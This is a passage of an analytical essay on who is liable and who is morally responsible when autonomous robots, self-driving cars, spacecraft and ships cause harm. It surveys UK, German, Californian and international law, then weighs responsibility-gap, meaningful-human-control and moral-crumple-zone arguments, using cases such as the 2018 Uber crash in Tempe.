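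The national laws may also differ slightly. Finland and Sweden, for example, have proposed letting people use the presumptions without showing that their difficulties are "excessive". Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits this, since it generally prevents countries from adopting rules stricter or more lenient than its own.

### Naming a responsible party in advance

The hypothetical walker might spend years establishing which of five companies caused her injury. Several governments try to avoid this problem for road vehicles by naming a responsible party before any accident happens.

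Under the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will authorise a vehicle only if it has features that let it drive itself safely and legally. The *authorised self-driving entity* is the organisation responsible for how those features drive and whether they stay compliant. A person in the car who may need to take over is the *user-in-charge*, who generally isn't responsible for the driving while the feature is on. If nobody in the car has to take over, a licensed operator oversees the journey, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

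Under an earlier act from 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates people injured by an automated car that was driving itself, and can then claim against whoever was at fault. Injured people therefore avoid most of the dispute about software and sensors, but the insurer still faces it when making its own claim.

According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can also order a company that breaks the act's requirements to provide redress for loss, damage or even "inconvenience" or "annoyance". This could help people who suffer no physical injury, such as drivers stuck behind a row of stalled taxis, who would usually struggle to win a negligence or product claim.

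Much of the act has yet to take effect. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the draft safety principles, which set the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, still need Parliament's approval. Naming responsible entities therefore probably has little practical effect so far.

In Germany, the keeper of a driverless vehicle remains liable without fault for up to €10 million in personal injury claims per accident. The keeper must also provide a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch off the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously but must respond when it requests help. If the radio link fails, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The supervisor has personal duties and can be negligent, but an injured person can claim from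 the keeper without proving negligence.

California's rule for driverless cars covers traffic offences rather than compensation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the company that holds the vehicle's permit. The company must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. There is no automatic fine, but the department can use the notice when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. The notice might also help an injured person show what the car did, although it doesn't establish that the company owes them money.

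| Place | Responsible party | Start dates |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Authorised self-driving entity; licensed operator if nobody in the car has to take over; insurer pays injured people | Act passed 20 May 2024; parts in force from 2026; full framework planned for 2027 |
| Germany | Keeper pays; technical supervisor has defined duties | Act in force 28 July 2021; detailed regulation 1 July 2022 |
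| California | Permit holder receives notices of traffic offences | 1 July 2026 |

The provisions of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act take effect on different dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and software since 1 January 2026. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) says that restrictions on marketing vehicles as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027.

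Germany's approach is the most useful to an injured person today because it holds an easily identified party strictly liable. California's notices could improve how companies behave, but they don't provide compensation for injuries. None of the three approaches would clearly cover a survey robot on a hill path, since they were written for road vehicles.

### Damage from space robots

Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, states are liable for damage caused by spacecraft, even when a private company operates them. A *launching state* is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. It is liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, even if it was not at fault. If several states qualify, each can be held liable for the full amount.

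In space, the launching state is liable for damage to another state's spacecraft only if it was at fault. If one country's rover drove over another's instrument on Mars, the instrument's owner would have to show that the rover's operators had failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by ignoring a known steering fault. No investigator could visit the scene, and the rover's operators would control most of the evidence. For damage on Earth, the launching state is liable even without fault. The strict rule makes more sense there, because people on the ground accepted no risk and can't avoid falling debris.

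Under the Space Liability Convention, the injured person's government brings the claim, usually within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. Canada used this route after the Cosmos 954 crash, and the Soviet Union paid without admitting liability. The convention doesn't cover a launching state's own citizens, so when debris from the International Space Station hit a house in Florida in 2024, the American family had to seek compensation from NASA under American law.

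The convention also covers only injury and property damage. Galaxy 15's disruption of other operators' transmissions probably wouldn't have counted as damage unless it had harmed their satellites.

### Damage from autonomous ships

No comparable convention makes states pay for accidents with autonomous ships. Claims after a collision at sea generally depend on fault, and shipowners can often cap what they owe at an amount based on the ship's size. If an unforeseeable software fault caused a collision and the crew on shore did nothing wrong, the other ship's owner might recover nothing for negligence, but might still have a product liability claim against the software company.

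The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, has been developing a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. In 2025 it scheduled a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one for adoption by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. No binding international code exists yet. The code covers safe design and operation, including the role of a human master who may be on shore, so it won't settle who pays after an accident. It could still affect claims, because a court may treat failure to follow even a voluntary code as evidence of negligence. The code doesn't cover small underwater gliders and research vehicles.

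### Insurance and common-cause failures

Winning a claim is useful only if the defendant can pay. Road vehicles usually need insurance, and California requires driverless-car companies to show that they can pay $5 million in claims. Other robots may not need any. The EU's compulsory motor insurance covers vehicles over 25 kilograms only if their top speed exceeds 14 kilometres an hour, so the hypothetical survey robot would be too slow to be covered. Countries can require more, but if they don't, the walker's compensation might depend on whether the surveying firm chose to buy insurance.

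An insurer can easily handle unrelated accidents. Suppose 1,000 robots each injure someone once in 500 years on average, and a claim costs €100,000. The insurer expects two claims a year, or €200 per robot. If there is also a 1% annual chance of a faulty update that causes 50 injuries at once, the expected cost rises by only €50 per robot, but in a bad year the insurer has to find an extra €5 million. A policy with an annual limit of €1 million would cover five times the claims expected in an ordinary year, but only about a fifth of those in the bad year. Anyone who makes robot insurance compulsory should set the minimum cover high enough for a defect shared by a whole fleet, not only for a single accident.

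Insurers also need evidence of who or what was in control. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to vehicle data as one of the main unsettled questions in Britain. If the manufacturer refuses to share the data, an insurer that has paid the injured person may be unable to recover the money from the company that caused the crash.

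An owner who neglects software updates can also lose insurance cover. Under the British act of 2018, the insurer still pays the injured stranger, but may be able to recover the money from an insured person who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. This seems fair as long as owners can get the updates, but they often can't once the manufacturer has closed.

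### Contracts that shift the cost

Companies often agree in advance who will bear the cost of a claim. In an *indemnity*, one company promises to repay another. Suppose the workshop promises to repay the manufacturer up to €10,000 for claims involving poor maintenance. If the manufacturer pays the walker €60,000 on such a claim, it recovers €10,000 and bears the other €50,000, even if the workshop was mostly to blame.

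Such contracts don't bind the walker, who never signed them. The European Union's directive also prohibits companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. Companies remain largely free to divide the cost between themselves. The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to recover money from a small software supplier, which can protect the supplier from a claim for more than it is worth.

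Legal 500 recommends that contracts also cover recall costs and access to data after an accident. Access to data can matter more than the indemnity, because an operator entitled to €1 million from a software supplier may recover nothing if the supplier controls the only logs that show whether its software was at fault.

### When the manufacturer no longer exists

A field robot can outlast the company that made it. If that company has closed, the walker can still sue the operator or the workshop for negligence, and the software supplier if its software was defective. The manufacturer's old insurance may cover the accident. Some policies cover accidents that happen while the policy is in force, even if the claim comes later, but others cover only claims made during the policy. Neither kind normally covers an accident that happens years after the company stopped paying premiums. If the accident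 is covered, British law lets an injured person claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer.

For products from outside the Union, the EU directive also allows claims against the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, among others. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify a liable company or its own supplier within a month of being asked. A distributor that names a bankrupt European manufacturer has met this requirement, so the walker may still get no compensation.

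Countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but they don't have to. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament has made a non-binding request for the government to consider a privately financed fund and compulsory insurance for authorised representatives. A fund paid for by robot manufacturers would be sensible, since every company would contribute while it was still in business.

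The UK act provides a procedure for changing, suspending or withdrawing a vehicle's authorisation if its responsible entity no longer exists. This could take unsupported vehicles off the road before they injure anyone. Nothing similar generally applies to an old survey robot, so its operator has to decide whether it is still safe without updates. An operator that keeps using the robot after learning of a serious defect that nobody can fix would have a weak defence against a negligence claim.

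## Whether anyone is morally responsible

A company can owe compensation for an accident without having done anything wrong, so a court's award doesn't settle who is to blame. People use the word *responsible* for at least four things, which come apart in the invented case of the survey robot that broke a walker's leg:

| Meaning | What it requires | In the walker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | An act or event that led to it | The worn sensor and the faulty update |
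| Owing compensation | A legal ground for payment | Possibly the manufacturer, however careful it was |
| Being answerable | A role that obliges someone to explain what happened and why | The surveying firm for the route, the software supplier for the update |
| Deserving blame | Wrongdoing by someone who had enough control and knowledge to act differently | Anyone who knew about the worn sensor and ignored it; perhaps nobody |

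When a human driver causes harm, the driver is usually both morally and legally responsible. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* gives the example of a drunk driver who injures a pedestrian, deserves the blame, pays compensation and goes to prison. A robot can cause the same injury, but it can't deserve blame, and the people who made or used it may have done nothing wrong.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

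Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a robot does. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A person deserves blame for a machine's act only if they had enough control over the machine and could foresee what it would do.
- Nobody has that control or foresight over some acts of a machine that learns.
- Therefore nobody deserves blame for those acts.

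Matthias thinks the operating manual of an ordinary machine divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A manual can't divide responsibility this way for a learning machine, because nobody can write down in advance everything the machine will do.

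One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that records how hard each stretch of ground was to cross and uses this to choose later routes. The rover drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. He adds that some learning machines have to make mistakes in order to improve, and that the maker of a robot working out of sight may not hear of a fault until much later.

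*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they couldn't predict. The commander isn't to blame for a choice the aircraft made. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow holds that someone must be responsible for deaths in a just war, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and has to adapt its morals and laws instead.

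Sparrow's argument requires a machine that makes real decisions without being responsible for them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that this idea is incoherent. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers partly answers this, since a child can make choices without being fully responsible for them. But no robot in the earlier sections comes close to a child's ability to choose. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. By the same reasoning, whoever sends out a rover or a taxi accepts the risk that it will go wrong, so his argument gives little reason to think there is a responsibility gap for today's field robots.

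### Foreseeing a type of failure

The premise about foresight is too strong if it means that someone must foresee the particular accident. A driver who shuts their eyes for ten seconds on a busy street can't know whom they will hit, but is clearly to blame if they hit someone. It is enough that they could foresee that kind of accident and could have avoided the risk.

This sort of foresight can be quite precise for a fleet. Suppose each robot has a 0.1% chance of injuring someone in a year. The owner of one robot can reasonably expect no injury. A company with 3,000 robots should expect about three injuries a year, and the chance of at least one is about 95%. Even though the company can't predict where or when these injuries will happen, it can't claim they were unforeseeable.

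Matthias considers this reply in a footnote. He says that a statistic, such as that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. He is right that it is no guarantee, but people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing that it will end badly.

Whether the company is to blame for injuries it foresaw depends on how useful the robots are, what further precautions would cost, and whether something safer could do the same job. If the company took every reasonable precaution and its robots injure fewer people than the drivers they replace, perhaps nobody is to blame for the three injuries. When a technician loses a remotely driven rover in a Martian sandstorm, Matthias calls it an accident and accepts that society bears the cost. The same answer seems acceptable for a learning robot whose makers and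 operators were equally careful.

### Decisions that people control

The premise about control is most plausible at the moment of the accident, when the robot is acting alone. But people decided earlier to deploy it, and they keep deciding how to maintain it and whether to withdraw it. Nobody could have predicted exactly how Autosub2 would fail on its last dive, but people chose to send it under the ice without a formal risk assessment. Waymo also chose to resume freeway driving before all of its cars had the new software.

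Most of the failures in earlier sections also had little to do with machines learning in the field. Whether carefully or carelessly, people set Spirit's memory limits, wrote the rule that made the Cruise car pull over after a side impact, and installed the update that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses.

A robot that keeps learning is a harder case, though engineers can still limit what the learning can change. Matthias's rover could learn which ground is easy to cross while a fixed rule kept it off slopes steeper than 20 degrees. The rover could still fall into a hole hidden under sand, but the engineers would at least control one way it could be lost.

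Sending a robot among people is reckless if it is so unpredictable that nobody can estimate what kinds of mistake it will make or how often. Whoever does so deserves blame when it injures someone. Danaher objects to extending recklessness to every autonomous machine that might do harm, because society doesn't treat the makers of other useful devices this way. He is right about machines with known and modest risks. The charge applies only where nobody has measured the risk, and it is much weaker on Mars, where the robot can harm only itself and its mission.

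A real gap is more likely to arise when knowledge is divided. The workshop may have known that the survey robot's sensor was worn but not that the update had removed the speed limit, while the software supplier knew about that change but not that some robots had worn sensors. Each then deserves only a little blame, and their combined blame may seem too small for a broken leg. Danaher expects this to be common when large teams build a robot. Some of the missing blame may belong to managers who never arranged for the two to share what they knew.

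### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead ask how to design a robot, and the organisation around it, so that someone remains responsible. Their account began with weapons, but they extend it to self-driving cars. It has two conditions.

*Tracking* means that the robot's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so the robot would act differently if either were different. Software that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs is an example of a failure of tracking. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were mostly right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

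The Cruise car failed this condition in October 2023. The relevant reason was that a car mustn't move with a person underneath it, but the car's behaviour depended on which side its software had classified as the point of contact.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the robot understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. This person doesn't have to be present. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The same person needs both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon.

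Meeting both conditions doesn't make a robot's behaviour good. A commander who deliberately uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it, which is why the commander is to blame. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. A taxi that stops in its lane might fit the company's reasons for caution but not the reasons an ambulance crew behind it has for needing to pass.

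### Control without contact

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control doesn't require closeness in space or time, so a robot that is out of contact for months could in principle meet both conditions.

A robot can track the reasons its designers anticipated. An underwater vehicle can be programmed to turn back when its battery runs low, and that rule still serves its operator's purpose after three months without contact. Suppose, however, that in the second month the authorities close part of the survey area to protect breeding seals. The operator now has a strong reason to keep the vehicle out, but the vehicle can't respond to it and continues to track the reasons people had at launch.

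How much this matters depends on how quickly conditions change. If the instructions have a 5% chance of becoming wrong each month, they have a 74% chance of still being right after six months and a 29% chance after two years. An operator can improve these odds by sending the vehicle somewhere that changes slowly, or by having it surface for new instructions. The vehicle could also carry a command-loss timer that sends it home or to a safe waiting place, though this helps only if it can still get there.

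Tracing is easier to satisfy. A person who understood the vehicle and its surroundings can be responsible for launching it, however long it stays away. If the vehicle learns while it is away, though, that person's understanding goes out of date. A fair judgement would then depend on whether they understood the limits on what it could learn.

### Compensation and the wish to punish

Danaher accepts that strict liability and insurance can ensure that injured people are compensated, but argues that this leaves a *retribution gap*. As robots cause more harm, the people who suffer it will still look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, but the robot can't deserve it, and its makers often neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it.

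His evidence that people want to punish is reasonably good. He cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and others in which people based punishments on what the offender deserved, even when they claimed to favour deterrence. But these experiments don't show how strongly people would want to punish someone after an accident in which nobody had been careless.

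Danaher fears that people will punish a scapegoat, or lose trust in the law if it punishes nobody. He also thinks the gap could give an opportunity to those who want criminal justice to focus on preventing harm.

There are several replies to his argument:

- People might simply blame the robot. In a 2006 experiment that Danaher cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. He answers that this would satisfy the wish by fooling people, and that a manufacturer might design robots to attract blame that it deserved itself.
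- Senior managers could accept responsibility in advance, as military commanders do for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work but could be unfair. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them.
- The wish itself may be a poor guide to justice. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions behind it don't justify punishment where nobody is a clear candidate for blame.

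The last reply is persuasive about what the law should do, but it doesn't remove the wish, and an injured person may still find compensation inadequate. A full explanation, an apology and proof that the company has corrected the fault might meet some of that need without punishing anyone. Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging denied people such an explanation, and some people were to blame for that failure.

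### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on a human who had limited control over an automated system, such as the pilots of Air France flight 447. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. In EPIC's summary of the idea, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

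The death of Elaine Herzberg is a good test of this idea. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. KPBS (2019) reports that the system wasn't designed to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian or to brake for an imminent collision. Uber relied on the operator for that, and she was looking down towards her phone.

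The operator could probably have prevented the death. At about 70 kilometres an hour, the car covered roughly 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 56 metres to stop, which leaves some margin even if Herzberg was harder for a person to see in the dark.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It also lists Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's limited oversight of testing.

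Uber had made that complacency more dangerous. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reports. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber's claim is correct, a safer design was possible.

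Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber as a company. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, more than five years before the plea.

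This case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The operator had a clear duty and the means to carry it out, so some of the blame was hers. But managers decided how many people would sit in the car, how closely to supervise them, and how much would depend on one person's attention. Prosecutors may have charged nobody else because they need proof of a specific crime, but this left one person with all the criminal blame for a failure that the NTSB attributed to several parties. The case also does not support the idea of a responsibility gap, because many people had control and could foresee this type of accident.

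The Tempe case is an imperfect guide to unattended robots because a supervisor was aboard. When nobody is in the car, the nearest person may be a remote assistant, such as the one who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. An assistant who sees a few images for a few seconds has much less control than the Uber operator had. Blaming that assistant for a collision would fit Elish's description better than the Tempe case does, particularly if the images arrived late or the company had set a target for quick answers.

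### Responsibility over years

The Uber operator had been driving for about 19 minutes when the crash happened. When a robot works for years, it is harder to find anyone who both understood it and had control. If three engineers each understand a different part of an inspection robot, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three are still there after five years is about 9%. In that time, the company may have updated the software dozens of times, and builders may have moved walls and doors at the site.

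If the robot then injures someone, the engineer who designed it may truthfully say that it now runs different software in a different building, and the current manager may truthfully say that they inherited it. Knowledge can also be lost without anyone leaving. In a test on Earth, the free memory of the Mars rover Spirit shrank, but nobody analysed the data in time.

One remedy is to name a duty-holder, a person who must know the robot's condition and can stop it. This affects moral responsibility because keeping the robot in service becomes that person's continuing decision. Even a manager who inherited the robot and had no say in its design chooses each week to let it run. German law already gives the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle some duties of this kind.

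In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous military robots do. Such a promise can make someone answerable, and perhaps liable to pay, but it can't make them deserve blame for an event they had no way to foresee or prevent, just as agreeing to pay a friend's speeding fines doesn't make someone to blame for the speeding.

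A named duty-holder could also become a moral crumple zone. A company might give the title to a junior employee who receives no fault reports and would lose their job for stopping a profitable service. To prevent this, the duty-holder needs prompt notice of faults, software updates and changes at the site, enough time to study them, and protection from punishment for stopping the robot as a precaution. A successor should review the robot's limits and known faults before accepting the post. If nobody is willing to accept it on those terms, the company should stop using the robot.

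The power to stop a robot is useless while nobody can reach it, so for a vehicle under an ice shelf, the duty-holder's main decision is whether to launch. The director who approved Autosub3's dives after a formal risk assessment had nearly this role. If Autosub3 had disappeared, the director would have had to explain the decision but probably wouldn't have deserved blame for it.
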